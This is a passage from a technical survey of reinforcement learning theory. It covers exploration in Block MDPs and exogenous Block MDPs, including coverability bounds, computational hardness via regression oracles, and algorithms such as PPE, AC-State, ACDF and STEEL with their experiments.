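Most of the failures involve structure in the value function. In the trees, each of the two actions has an optimal value of 0 or 1 in every state, so four groups of states are enough to preserve all the optimal action values. But the agent needs a decoder to tell which group an observation belongs to, and the values barely help it learn one. It can check a value only by reaching a reward, which takes a whole episode and eliminates one shift. In a Block MDP with few states, the agent can instead test a decoder on every transition it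 records, because observations from different states tend to come before or after different observations.

Value structure also helps little when no decoding is necessary. Uehara and colleagues cite results showing that an agent may need exponentially many samples even when it is given features in which the optimal action values are exactly linear. Structure in the transitions is more useful, but in the trees even complete knowledge of the latent transitions is not enough.

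### Pushforward coverability

The broadest condition that Amortila and colleagues prove to be sufficient is a limit on how precisely a single action can steer the agent. For each latent state s′, take the highest probability with which any state and action lead directly to it, and add these up over all s′:

C = Σ max P(s′ | s, a).

The largest such sum at any step is the environment's pushforward coverability, C. It is at most the number of latent states, and at most d in a low-rank MDP of rank d. C can be small even when there are infinitely many states. For example, if every movement of an arm lands at a random point within a range that covers 1% of the possible positions, C is about 100, however finely one measures position. In the N trees, C is N² because the agent can reach each of the N² leaves with certainty from the node above it.

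Rich observations leave C unchanged because an observation's highest probability is its state's highest probability times the probability that the state emits it, and the emission probabilities for each state add up to 1.

Amortila and colleagues prove that if the agent also has a class of candidate latent models that contains the true one, the number of episodes it needs is at most polynomial in C, the number of actions, the horizon and 1/ε. This bound also grows with the logarithms of the sizes of the model class and Φ, and with log log S, which is only about 5 for 10^100 states.

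The proof by Amortila and colleagues uses GOLF, the fully observed method on which m-GOLF is based. GOLF can reliably discard wrong value functions only if its function class also contains the result of applying one step of dynamic programming to each candidate. This result depends on how often a wrong decoder confuses each pair of states, which the agent cannot calculate without the emission probabilities. They avoid the problem by using random combinations of the latent transition probabilities as features. A number of features roughly proportional to C is enough to approximate all the required results without the agent knowing them. The theorem bounds only the number of episodes needed and does not provide a practical algorithm.

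### Reusing an algorithm made for visible states

A stronger property, algorithmic modularity, would let a designer run any algorithm for visible states on decoded ones. Amortila and colleagues propose a procedure called O2L. In each round, it fits a decoder to the data so far, starts a fresh copy of the chosen algorithm, and runs it for K episodes, treating the decoded states as the true ones. After T rounds, it returns one of the T resulting policies at random. O2L can't work for the N trees as it stands, so it needs extra information or stronger assumptions.

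One version assumes that the agent learns the true latent states after each training episode, as it might in a simulator. Fitting the decoder is then ordinary classification. In the N trees, a single revealed state identifies the shift. For any latent dynamics, O2L's expected loss exceeds that of the chosen algorithm with visible states by at most a term of order HK log|Φ|/T, which shrinks as the number of rounds T grows. If the chosen algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes, O2L needs on the order of H log|Φ|/ε⁵, so halving the error takes 32 times as many episodes instead of four.

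In the other version, the agent never sees the latent states. It learns a decoder and a latent model together, so that the model predicts the code of the next observation from the current code and the action. Deep reinforcement learning uses similar self-predictive losses. Used alone, this objective can collapse, giving every observation the same code, as bisimulation can without a reward. O2L therefore favours latent models in which a high reward is possible. Before the agent has seen any reward, a high reward is not possible in the collapsed model.

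The guarantee requires a class of models rich enough to describe what the agent sees through a wrong decoder. It also requires small coverability, which is the sum, over all latent states, of the highest probability with which any policy visits each state. If an algorithm needs 1/ε² episodes when the latent states are visible, the bound grows as 1/ε¹⁴, which is 10¹⁴ at ε = 0.1 before any other factors. Amortila and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the objective can be implemented efficiently. The result justifies self-prediction in principle, but the bound is far too large to explain why the method works in practice.

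### The open cases

Another open question in the classification is whether small coverability is enough without the richer model class. Coverability is a weaker requirement than pushforward coverability because it gives little weight to states that the agent rarely gets the chance to steer towards. In the N trees, any policy reaches a given leaf with probability at most 1/N, since the episode has to start in the right tree. Coverability is therefore N instead of N². The question remains open for the trees because a lower bound of N/log N episodes does not rule out learning in a number of episodes polynomial in N.

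They do not settle the case of bisimulation either. A bisimulation has to put the roots of all N trees in separate groups, because each root needs a different sequence of actions. Measured by the number of groups, the problem is therefore large even when the state is visible. A positive answer would need a method whose complexity depends on the number of groups instead of the number of latent states, and the known Block MDP algorithms do not easily extend to this.

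None of these questions appears to have been settled since 2024. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent with only a list of candidate policies may be unable to learn efficiently, even if coverability is small. The hard examples are again combination locks. The result leaves open what an agent with both a decoder class and a class of latent models could achieve.

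## How much computation decoding requires

The guarantees so far bound the number of episodes an agent needs, but not the computing time. An agent may have enough data to identify the right decoder and still have no practical way of finding it.

The log|Φ| calculation assumes a learner that checks every candidate against the data. A computer can do this instantly for the 1,771 ways to choose three bits out of 23. But a tiny neural network with 1,000 eight-bit weights has 2^8000 possible settings, or about 10^2408. Although the same calculation requires only about 555,000 labelled examples to bring the error down to 1%, no computer could try all the settings. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) note in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that the number of networks with n neurons is exponential in n, so enumerating them takes exponential time.

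### Easy to identify, hard to find

Some large classes can be searched without testing every decoder. Suppose the latent state is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 observed bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are about 10^30 subsets, but roughly 7,200 labelled examples are enough to find a good one. If every label is correct, the learner doesn't need to test each subset, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2 and Gaussian elimination solves 100 such equations in a fraction of a second.

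A few wrong labels ruin this shortcut, because elimination adds equations together and their errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability ½ − ε, the sum of t equations has a correlation of (2ε)^t with the correct value, as *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains. With 10% of labels wrong, a sum of ten equations is wrong about 45% of the time. An algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman searches for small groups of equations whose sum leaves only one unknown, then takes a majority vote over many groups, but it still takes time 2^Θ(n/log n) for n bits. Researchers call this problem learning parity with noise and, according to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), widely conjecture that it is hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong.

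### Measuring difficulty against supervised learning

Learning a good policy in a Block MDP is at least as hard as the matching prediction problem. Theorists believe that supervised training of neural networks is intractable in the worst case, which would make reinforcement learning with them intractable in the worst case too. In practice, however, gradient descent often trains these networks well. A proof that reinforcement learning is hard, without a comparison to supervised learning, would therefore explain little about what makes exploration difficult.

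Theorists give the algorithm an oracle, a supervised-learning routine that they assume works. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time apart from its calls to the oracle. OLIVE, an early method for Block MDPs, is not oracle-efficient because it has to find the most optimistic value function among all those that fit the data. Under standard assumptions, this takes more than polynomial time even in small MDPs with visible states.

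Some oracles are much easier to build than others. Steier points out that for linear functions the oracle can be ridge regression, which is reliable and takes little compute, while for neural networks it is gradient descent, which has no worst-case guarantee. BRIEE's adversarial training is even more demanding because it has to solve a minimisation and a maximisation problem together.

Two simpler oracles organise the recent theory. In one-context regression, the learner receives pairs (x, y) whose average label depends only on the latent state:

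E[y | x] = f(φ*(x)),

where φ* is the correct decoder, and both φ* and f are unknown. The learner has to predict this average for new observations. In the combination lock, x could be an observation at the last level and y the reward for a particular action there, which averages ½ in some states and zero in others.

In two-context regression, the label depends on the latent states of two observations:

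E[y | x₁, x₂] = f(φ*(x₁), φ*(x₂)).

The definition also requires that x₁ and x₂ have no connection except through their latent states. HOMER's task of telling real transitions from imposters has this form once the action is fixed. Both oracles only have to make accurate predictions; they don't have to return a decoder.

### Exploration with less information than prediction

Golowich and colleagues construct Block MDPs in which exploring takes more computation than one-context regression. A simplified version has two latent states, 0 and 1, and two steps. The episode starts in a random state b, the agent picks an action a that is also 0 or 1, and the next state is b + a modulo 2. To be sure of reaching state 0, the agent must choose a = b, so it has to decode b from its observation.

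Each observation has three parts. The first is a random string u. The second is the parity of a secret subset of the bits of u, plus the state b, with the result flipped with probability ½ − δ. The third is an encrypted copy of b, so anyone who knows the secret can decode the state. The class Φ contains one decoder for each possible secret.

In the regression problem, suppose each observation comes with a label that equals b with probability ½ + ε. Adding the label to the second part of the observation cancels b and leaves a noisy parity of u, which is wrong with probability ½ − 2δε. An exploring agent has no label and can only compare the two observations from one episode. Adding their second parts and the action also cancels b, but the result contains the noise of both observations and is wrong with probability ½ − 2δ². For δ = 0.01 and a label that is right 75% of the time, the regression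 learner's parities are correct 50.5% of the time, compared with 50.02% for the exploring agent's.

Golowich and colleagues prove this disadvantage is real by turning any successful exploration algorithm into a solver for the noisier parity problem. If exploration took only slightly longer than regression, a parity algorithm for noise level ½ − δ would yield one for roughly ½ − δ². Repeating the argument replaces δ² with δ⁴, δ⁸ and so on, until the resulting algorithm is faster than any known. This would contradict their assumption that, when parities are correct with probability only ½ + 2^(−n/log log n), no algorithm can find an n-bit secret in time 2^(cn/log log n), for any constant c.

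The usual definition of a policy cover lets each policy fall short of the best by a moderate factor. Random play meets this definition in the two-step example because it reaches each of the two states half the time, so the full construction has more steps. Each state contains a fresh random bit and a count of how many times the agent's action has matched the bit so far. An agent that can decode always reaches the maximum count, whereas random play reaches it with probability 1/2^(H−1).

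For any constant C, the proof gives a family of such environments in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor of at least (HAS log|Φ|)^C, where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions and S the number of latent states. The result has several restrictions:

- It concerns reward-free exploration. The episodes are so short that random play covers them cheaply compared with the cost of regression, so the argument does not separate regression from maximising a given reward.
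- The regression problem is only easier for observations that come from these environments, not for every distribution of inputs.
- Both problems are hard, and the gap is small relative to their cost. Exploration might still take no more than the square of the time that regression takes.

### When an agent has nothing to predict

A second theorem of Golowich and colleagues covers learning from rewards and shows that an agent may be unable to use a regression oracle even when given one. In the environments it considers, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities over latent states. An agent that cannot yet decode therefore learns nothing by comparing the observations that follow different sequences, and it has no other source of informative labels. If sufficiently secure pseudorandom permutations exist, any algorithm needs either exponential time or an oracle with exponentially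 small error. Regression is itself hard in these environments, so the theorem rules out reducing the problem to regression but does not show that exploration is harder than regression.

When the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can use the action sequence as a label, as PCID does, and Golowich and colleagues show that one-context regression is then enough. One-context regression is also enough when episodes last one step, or when the agent is given data that already cover every state. The difficulty arises only when the agent has to explore over several steps with random dynamics.

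### Two-context regression as a minimal oracle

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, prove that two-context regression is a minimal oracle (both sufficient and necessary) for reward-free exploration in Block MDPs if Φ is regular. Φ is regular if the environment has two special states that every candidate decoder recognises, such as a state whose screen always reads "game over".

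The proof of sufficiency uses a version of HOMER that no longer assumes a lower bound on reachability. This version repeats the whole process so that states it discovers late can help it find others.

Necessity requires the opposite construction, which uses an exploration algorithm to solve an arbitrary two-context regression problem. For each data point (x₁, x₂, y), Rohatgi and Foster simulate a two-step episode:

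1. They show the agent x₁, and its action is a number a between 0 and 1, which serves as a guess for y.
2. They show x₂ with probability 1 − (a − y)², and otherwise one of the special states.

A good guess therefore makes x₂ more likely to appear. Suppose that for a certain x₁, y is 1 in 70% of the cases where x₂ comes from latent state s. Guessing 0.7 lets these episodes through 79% of the time, and any other guess lets fewer through. So a policy that reaches s as often as possible must predict y well whenever x₂ comes from s. An exploration algorithm has to return such a policy for every state.

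These policies use only x₁, so one more step combines them into a predictor that uses both observations. One-context regression estimates each policy's expected error as a function of x₂. Given x₂, the final predictor selects the policy with the smallest estimated error and returns that policy's prediction from x₁.

This proof depends on a demanding definition of exploration, which requires the cover to reach every state almost as often as the best policy does. Rohatgi and Foster leave open whether a weaker oracle would be enough for an agent that only has to maximise one reward, or to reach each state at a reasonable fraction of the best policy's rate.

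### What resets change

In the standard model, an agent can only start new episodes. With resets, it can also return to any observation it has seen before and try an action there. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this kind of access a local simulator. Many physics simulators and games can save and restore their state. In language-model training, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that resets require nothing extra, because feeding a prompt and a partial answer back into the model restores the earlier situation.

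Resets let the agent create labels that depend on only one new observation. Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm saves m observations x₁, …, x_m from one level. It repeatedly resets to one of them at random, takes a random action, and records the next observation x′. For each saved observation i and action a, it then trains a predictor to answer a fixed question: did x′ come from x_i and a? The best possible answer is the probability

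P(x′ | x_i, a) / Σ P(x′ | x_j, ã),

where the sum runs over all saved observations and actions. As in PCID, the chance that the latent state emits x′ appears in every term and cancels, so the answer depends only on the latent state of x′. This is one-context regression. Without resets, an agent with camera images sees each x_i only once, so it gets a single example of what follows and cannot train a separate predictor for it.

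Together with the hardness result for ordinary episodes, this is strong evidence that resets save computation. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes that when Φ contains the correct decoder, the agent can learn from a small number of samples in ordinary episodes, without resets. With resets, the agent may need slightly less than one-context regression, since Rohatgi and Foster prove only that the version with noiseless labels is necessary. Label noise makes a large difference for parities, but not for many other classes.

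### Low-rank MDPs are harder

Rohatgi and Foster prove that the natural extension of one-context regression to low-rank MDPs is not enough for exploration, even with resets. Their proof uses environments with two latent states and decoders that check which side of a hyperplane an observation falls on. Regression over these decoders takes polynomial time, so the result separates regression from exploration more sharply than the parity construction, where both are hard.

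The environments resemble combination locks with a hidden correct action at each step. The next observation comes from one of two distributions, depending on the latent state and on whether the agent chose correctly. No fast algorithm can distinguish the two distributions from each other or from random noise, so an agent using one can't tell whether it has made progress. The agent could still learn from a reasonable number of samples if it had unlimited computing time.

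The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors is a hard problem, which follows from standard assumptions about lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that an AI-discovered attack on lattice cryptography requires a quantum computer and works only on lattices with special structure, so the attack does not threaten those assumptions.

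The algorithm for Block MDPs fails in low-rank MDPs because the emission probability no longer cancels. The probability of x′ can depend on details of x′ that no candidate decoder captures. Rohatgi and Foster suggest that an oracle that estimates ratios of transition probabilities might restore efficient exploration.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem with stronger assumptions. Besides the candidates for μ, their algorithm Opt-AC must be able to simulate its learned model and needs a sampling distribution that covers what the best policy would visit in that model. For a task with 20 steps, each round takes one model fit and at most 190 regressions. Earlier methods find the best policy in the model directly. This would require a regression error as low as about ε²/A^(2H) under the best known reduction to regression, or 10^−26 for four actions and ε = 0.1. Opt-AC only has to evaluate policies,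 which requires an error of about ε²/H², or 0.000025, again ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues do not prove that the direct approach must require such accuracy.

### Consequences for practical systems

The theory gives a reason to train encoders on pairs of observations. Predicting only rewards or values is a one-context task, which may provide no useful signal until the agent has explored. Contrastive losses and inverse models compare observations from different times, a kind of task that two-context regression formalises.

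A designer who controls the training environment can make the problem easier. Being able to reset the environment reduces the problem to one-context regression. *To Distill or Decide?* notes that access to the true state during training also reduces computation, because the agent can learn its decoder using the true states as labels.

These hardness results do not imply that a particular deep network will fail on camera images. The hard environments hide their states behind encryption or noise designed to defeat every fast algorithm, unlike ordinary scenes. The positive results do not guarantee a practical algorithm either, because they assume that the oracle works and "polynomial" allows very large exponents. For a 20-level lock with three latent states and ε = 0.1, Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm for ordinary episodes requires the regression oracle's error to be below 10^−179.

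## Separating what the agent controls from what it does not

A Block MDP requires the noise in each image to be independent of the noise in earlier images, so in most scenes it needs far more latent states than the task does. The combination lock's coin flips are independent in this way, but the position of a duck swimming across a pond is not, because where the duck is in one image helps predict where it will be in the next. The latent state therefore has to include the duck and everything else in view that changes gradually, even if none of it is relevant to the task.

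### The exogenous Block MDP

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, introduced a model for such scenes. In their example, an agent walks along a path beside a pond. Its camera shows where it is on the path, but also ducks, passers-by, swaying trees and changing light. The exogenous Block MDP, or Ex-BMDP, splits the latent state into an endogenous state s, which the agent's actions can affect, and an exogenous state ξ, which evolves regardless of them. Each part has its own dynamics:

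P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ).

The starting values of s (the part the agent controls) and ξ (the part it does not) are also independent. The ducks therefore don't react to the walker and never block the path. Each image depends on both s and ξ, and a perfect decoder could recover either one from the image.

Suppose the path has 10 positions and the background contains 20 independent objects, each in one of two states. The scene then has 2^20 possible backgrounds and about 10.5 million joint states, but only 10 endogenous states. An algorithm whose data requirement grows with the square of the number of states needs about a trillion times as much data for the joint states as for the endogenous states. Treating the scene as a low-rank MDP does not avoid the problem, because the rank can also grow with the number of backgrounds.

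*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam et al., 2022) gives the example of *Link's Awakening*, a 1993 video game remade in 2019 with similar gameplay and new graphics. The remake takes up 5.8 gigabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for the original. A model that predicts whole images has to account for the graphics, but a player mostly needs to know the rules.

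Exploration also becomes simpler. Efroni and colleagues prove that if a set of policies ignores the background and reaches every endogenous state as often as possible, it also reaches every joint state as often as possible. If the agent wants to be on the bridge while the ducks are on the left, its best strategy is to go to the bridge every time, because it can't influence the ducks. Ten policies are therefore enough to cover all 10.5 million joint states. To find them, the agent needs a decoder that ignores the background.

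### Why HOMER splits states by background

HOMER learns its codes by training a classifier to tell real transitions from imposters. The odds that a transition is real are P(x′ | x, a) / ρ(x′), where ρ(x′) is the overall frequency of x′ in the data. If the agent ignored the background while collecting the data, these odds are the product of two factors:

[T(s′ | s, a) / ρ(s′)] · [T_ξ(ξ′ | ξ) / ρ(ξ′)].

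The first factor contains what HOMER needs for exploration, and the second depends only on the background. Suppose each of the 20 background objects has two states, spends half its time in each, and keeps its current state with probability 0.9 from one image to the next. In a typical real transition, two objects change and the second factor is about 1,600. In a typical imposter, the two images come from different episodes, so ten objects differ and the second factor is about 1/27,000. The classifier can therefore identify most imposters by comparing the background objects, without considering the agent's position.

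To make the best predictions, HOMER's encoder must therefore preserve the background. In a case where the background stays fixed throughout each episode, Efroni and colleagues prove that two images with the same position but different backgrounds are not backward inseparable. If the ducks are on the left now, they were on the left in the previous image too, so images with different ducks must have different pasts. HOMER then under-abstracts severely, because it needs a separate code and policy for every combination of position and background.

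### Why the last action is not enough

An inverse model predicts the action from observations before and after it. The one-step version uses two consecutive observations. The ducks' movements contain no information about which way the walker went, so an encoder trained on this task does not need to preserve them. But the encoder can also discard information that the agent needs.

In an example adapted from Lamb and colleagues, six rooms numbered 1 to 6 form a ring, and the agent can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay. Suppose the code merges opposite rooms, giving the groups {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}. Moving from the first group to the second is always clockwise, moving back is always anticlockwise, and the same holds for the other pairs. If the group doesn't change, the agent stayed. The inverse model therefore predicts every action perfectly, even though the code doesn't distinguish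 between opposite rooms.

Efroni and colleagues show that this kind of merging can ruin exploration even when the dynamics are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. Their combination lock has two good states at each level, a and b. One action leads from a to the next a, a different action leads from b to the next b, and no state can lead to both. When the agent arrives in a good state, the model can infer the action from whether the agent left a or b, so the code may merge the next a and the next b. An agent that trains one policy to reach this merged group will reach only a or only b, and it will never explore what lies beyond the other.

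### PPE: predicting the whole action sequence

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts the entire sequence of actions that led to an observation. It builds a policy cover level by level and stores one fixed action sequence for each endogenous state it has found. It moves to the next level in four steps.

1. It extends each stored sequence by every possible action. Three states and ten actions give 30 sequences.
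2. It repeatedly picks one of these sequences at random, carries it out and records the final observation.
3. It trains a classifier to predict from the observation which sequence produced it.
4. For each pair of sequences, it averages the absolute difference between the probabilities that the classifier assigns to them. If the average is close to zero, the two sequences lead to the same endogenous state, and PPE discards one of them.

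The background cancels because a fixed sequence of actions cannot influence it or react to it. Let v be a sequence that leads to observation x, with endogenous state s and exogenous state ξ. Then

P(x | v) = q(x | s, ξ) · P(s | v) · P(ξ).

PPE chooses all sequences equally often, so Bayes' rule gives

P(v | x) = P(x | v) / Σ P(x | v′) = P(s | v) / Σ P(s | v′),

where the sums run over all sequences v′. The emission probability q(x | s, ξ) and the background's probability P(ξ) appear in every term, so both cancel. Images of the same position receive the same prediction wherever the ducks are.

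The comparison in the fourth step is also simple when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose that m of the n sequences lead to state s. On images from s, the best classifier gives each of those m sequences probability 1/m and the others zero. Two sequences that lead to the same state therefore always have equal probabilities, and their average difference is zero. If they lead to different states, their probabilities differ by 1/m on images from either state, where m is the number of sequences that lead to that state. Those images make up a share m/n of the total, so each state adds 1/n and the average difference is 2/n. For 30 sequences this is about 0.067, and PPE discards a sequence when the measured difference is at most 5/(8n), or about 0.021.

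PCID's version for deterministic dynamics also labels observations with action sequences. PPE needs less computation and, unlike that version, doesn't require the user to supply an upper bound on the number of states.

### Why the agent must not react to the background

The cancellation can fail if the agent's policy reacts to what it sees. Suppose the ducks stay on one side of the pond for the whole episode and the walker turns left exactly when they are on the left. Any later image with the ducks on the left then shows that the walker turned left, wherever the walker is by then. The probability of a background depends on which actions the agent took, so P(ξ) no longer cancels. An encoder trained to predict actions from this data will learn to encode which side the ducks are on.

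Policies that react only to the endogenous state don't cause this problem. But to follow one, the agent already needs a decoder, and an imperfect decoder may make different mistakes for different backgrounds. PPE doesn't need a decoder to act because it chooses all its actions in advance.

This solution requires each action sequence to lead to nearly the same state every time. Efroni and colleagues prove that PPE finds a policy cover after a number of episodes of order

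S²A²H log(|F|SAH/δ),

where S is the number of endogenous states and F is the class of classifiers. For 10 positions, four actions and 20 steps, S²A²H is 32,000, however many backgrounds there are. The sum of the absolute differences between the true transition probabilities and those of some deterministic environment may be at most 1/(4SH). In this example the limit is 1/800, so an action may have an unintended result at most once in about 1,600 tries. The starting position must be almost fixed too. The stochastic lock that PCID solved, where 10% of good actions go astray, is far outside this limit.

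### PPE's experiments

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on their lock with 5, 10, 20 and 40 levels and ten actions. At 40 levels, random play earns the full reward with probability 10^-40. The background is a string of H bits, each of which flips with probability 0.1 at every step. Each observation is formed by combining the state and the background with Gaussian noise and then mixing all the coordinates.

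PPE solved the locks at all four lengths. PPO solved none of them within 500,000 episodes, and PPO with a novelty bonus solved only the locks with 5 and 10 levels. HOMER, a version of HOMER with a one-step inverse model, and a deep bisimulation method all failed at every length. These results are medians over five runs.

A separate test on a two-level lock showed why two of the methods failed. HOMER learned an accurate decoder when there was no correlated background, but its accuracy fell sharply when 100 background bits were added. The one-step inverse model lost little accuracy with the background, but it confused the two good states with or without it. Efroni and colleagues call this under-abstraction in their discussion of the results, but by their own definition it is over-abstraction, since the model merges states that the agent must distinguish.

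PPE was also tested on a 7 × 7 grid world with camera-like images. The agent's position and direction form the endogenous state, and five coloured ellipses drift across the picture independently of its actions. The more serious error PPE can make is to merge action sequences that lead to different states, because it may then stop visiting one of those states. It made no such errors with 200,000 episodes per time step. PPE can also fail to merge sequences that lead to the same state, which only makes exploration less efficient. With 500,000 episodes per time step, this happened in 56 of the roughly 200,000 pairs compared. The agent earned the highest possible reward by planning in the learned model. HOMER's decoder was no better than random guessing in a two-level version of the task.

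Both environments have deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, as PPE requires. The results are good evidence that a correlated background alone can make earlier methods fail, but they don't show how PPE would perform when actions have uncertain outcomes.

### AC-State: predicting an action from a later observation

A robot in a house can't return to exactly the same state every few minutes. AC-State, the method of Lamb and colleagues, learns from one continuous stream of observations and actions. It trains an encoder f to predict the action at time t from the current observation and one that arrives k steps later, by minimising

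−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k),

with k chosen at random between 1 and a maximum K. This is a multi-step inverse model. MusIK also infers an action from a later observation, but its guarantee counts the background as part of the latent state.

The longer gap corrects the error in the ring of six rooms. Suppose the agent starts in room 2 and moves twice. If it ends in room 4, its first move was clockwise, but if it ends in room 1, it first moved anticlockwise or stayed. A code that merges rooms 1 and 4 loses this difference, so it predicts the first action less accurately than a code that keeps them apart.

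An encoder that copied the whole image would predict actions as well as one that discarded the background, so AC-State looks for the encoder whose output takes the fewest values among those that predict best. In practice, a bottleneck limits the information passing through the encoder and converts its output into one of a fixed number of discrete codes.

The theory assumes deterministic endogenous dynamics and a finite set of states, each reachable from every other. This excludes environments with irreversible mistakes, such as the combination lock with its dead state. The data must cover every state and action, and the agent's actions must not depend on the background. Lamb and colleagues argue that, with unlimited data, the method recovers the endogenous states under these conditions, but they do not bound how much data it needs.

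Their most convincing experiment used a real robot arm that moved among nine positions for six hours, producing 14,000 images. Behind it were a television playing a video, flashing lights and moving toys, and people walked past. The researchers then trained a separate network to read the arm's true position from each learned code:

| Method | Accuracy in reading the arm's position |
|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.83% |
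| One-step inverse model | 86.75% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.05% |
| Predicting the next image | 21.30% |
| Reconstructing the current image | 20.82% |

The one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts.

In a second experiment, the image showed nine mazes, each with a moving agent, but the learner controlled only one of the agents. Each maze had 68 states, so there were about 3 × 10^16 joint states. AC-State learned the controlled agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. In a harder version, some actions sent the agent back to the start. The agent used counts of its learned codes to choose rarely visited states as goals, and it reached all 68 states within 25,000 samples. Agents using three other representations reached 20 to 25 states. The agent explored every state when 80 codes were available, but only about 81% of them with 50 codes.

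A third experiment, on photographs of real houses, provides weaker evidence. AC-State recovered the agent's viewpoint and ignored random changes in the camera's elevation. But the "action" the model learned to predict was the identity of the next viewpoint, which is close to labelling the state directly.

### Two routes that confuse AC-State

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two gaps in the argument for AC-State, both concerning the number of steps between the observations. AC-State is guaranteed to separate two states only if the agent can reach either of them from some third state in exactly the same number of steps. Lamb and colleagues implicitly assumed that this number is never larger than the diameter D, the number of steps in the longest of the shortest routes between any two states.

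A small example shows that K can be too small even when it equals the diameter. A robot leaves a depot A by one of two routes. The left route goes through B and C and returns to A after three steps. The right route goes through D and returns after two. The diameter is 3, the distance from D to C. Starting from A, the robot can be at B or D after one step, at A or C after two, and at A, B or D after three. Within these three steps, C and D are never both possible after the same number of steps, so a model with K = 3 need not distinguish them. After four steps, the robot can be at either C or D, depending on its first action.

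A larger K fixes this problem. Levine and colleagues prove that if a suitable number of steps exists, it is at most 2D² + D, where D is the diameter, and that some environments need a number that grows as D². For a diameter of 20, the safe value of K is 820 instead of 20.

No value of K is large enough if the dynamics are periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some fixed number of steps. Suppose the right route has a second stop, E, so both routes take three steps. If the robot is at B or C one or two steps after leaving A, it went left, and if it is at D or E, it went right. The model is given the number of steps, so it can tell which way the robot went without distinguishing B from C or D from E. AC-State therefore merges each pair, which makes its latent dynamics wrong because {B, C} sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to A.

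Levine and colleagues correct this by adding a forward model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. If B and C share a code, the forward model can't predict what comes next, so training favours an encoder that separates them. With the forward model alone, the encoder could give every observation the same code, but that code would fail to predict actions. They prove that with unlimited data and a large enough K, the best encoder for the combined method, ACDF, identifies a correct endogenous state.

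Some mergers that look wrong are correct under this definition. In the ring of six rooms without the option to stay, every move takes the agent between an odd-numbered room and an even-numbered one. The parity of the room number therefore changes at every step whatever the agent does, so it counts as exogenous. The agent controls only which pair of opposite rooms it is in, so three codes are enough. The difference between rooms 1 and 4 would still matter to someone who wants the robot in room 1.

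In image-based mazes with ordinary dynamics, AC-State and ACDF both succeeded in 20 of 20 training runs. When the researchers made the dynamics periodic, AC-State succeeded in one run and ACDF in 19. They describe AC-State's failures as edge cases because an agent that can stay in place in even one state can adjust its arrival time at other states, so AC-State should succeed with K = D. In simulations, however, adding the forward model also reduced the data needed in cases where AC-State alone would have worked.

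### STEEL: guarantees without resets

AC-State and ACDF need no resets, but their theory doesn't bound how long the agent must explore. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) proved the first such bound for a single unbroken trajectory and a general class of encoders. Its algorithm, STEEL, uses loops instead of resets.

STEEL repeats a short list of actions. Because the endogenous dynamics are deterministic and the number of states is finite, the agent eventually cycles through the same states in the same order. It can then collect many images of one state under different backgrounds. To find the length of the cycle, STEEL checks whether a classifier can perfectly separate the images from one supposed position in the cycle from the images at others. If the two sets contain images of the same state, no classifier in the class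 is likely to separate them perfectly. STEEL uses the same test to recognise states that it found in earlier cycles.

STEEL then plans a new list of actions that is certain to include an untried transition, whichever known state the agent starts from. Each cycle adds at least one transition to the map, so STEEL needs at most SA cycles to learn all the latent dynamics. Finally, it revisits every state to collect enough images to train a decoder.

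Two images of the same state taken moments apart may also have nearly the same background, so STEEL leaves a gap between the samples it uses. The gap depends on the background's mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the background to become unpredictable from its earlier state. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of steps is of order

(S²AND + SAt + (S²D + St)/ε) · log(|F|/δ),

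where N and t are upper bounds supplied by the user on the number of states and the mixing time, D is the diameter, and ε is the decoder's permitted error on each state. The number of possible backgrounds does not appear in the formula. Levine and colleagues argue that any algorithm in this setting needs an upper bound on the mixing time.

STEEL succeeded in all 20 runs of each experiment. One experiment used a lock in which a wrong action returns the agent to the start, with observations of 512 bits, most of them slowly changing noise. STEEL took about 2 million steps when the lock had 20 states and 8 to 10 million when it had 40. In the nine-maze environment it took 41 million steps, thousands of times as many as AC-State or ACDF. Part of the difference comes from the conservative sample sizes that the proof requires. AC-State and ACDF also had the advantage of a network designed to focus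 on one maze, which STEEL's encoder class lacked.

STEEL requires strictly deterministic dynamics because a single unexpected transition can put the agent at the wrong point in its cycle and cause the algorithm to mislabel the images that follow. PPE tolerates rare unexpected transitions because their effects end with the episode. STEEL also assumes an oracle that always finds a perfect classifier when one exists, which is realistic for linear functions but not for deep networks.

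### Comparing the assumptions

Levine and colleagues note that two other algorithms allow random endogenous dynamics. ExoRL (2022) assumes that the observation already consists of separate variables and only has to find which of them the agent controls. An algorithm by Mhammedi and colleagues (2024) works with images but needs resets to earlier observations.

| Algorithm | How the agent starts again | Endogenous dynamics | Other main condition | Guarantee |
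|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | From almost the same state | Nearly deterministic | Fixed action sequences | Polynomial number of episodes |
| AC-State | Never | Deterministic, every state reachable | Actions ignore the background | Unlimited data only, with the exceptions above |
| ACDF | Never | Deterministic, every state reachable | Actions ignore the background | Unlimited data only |
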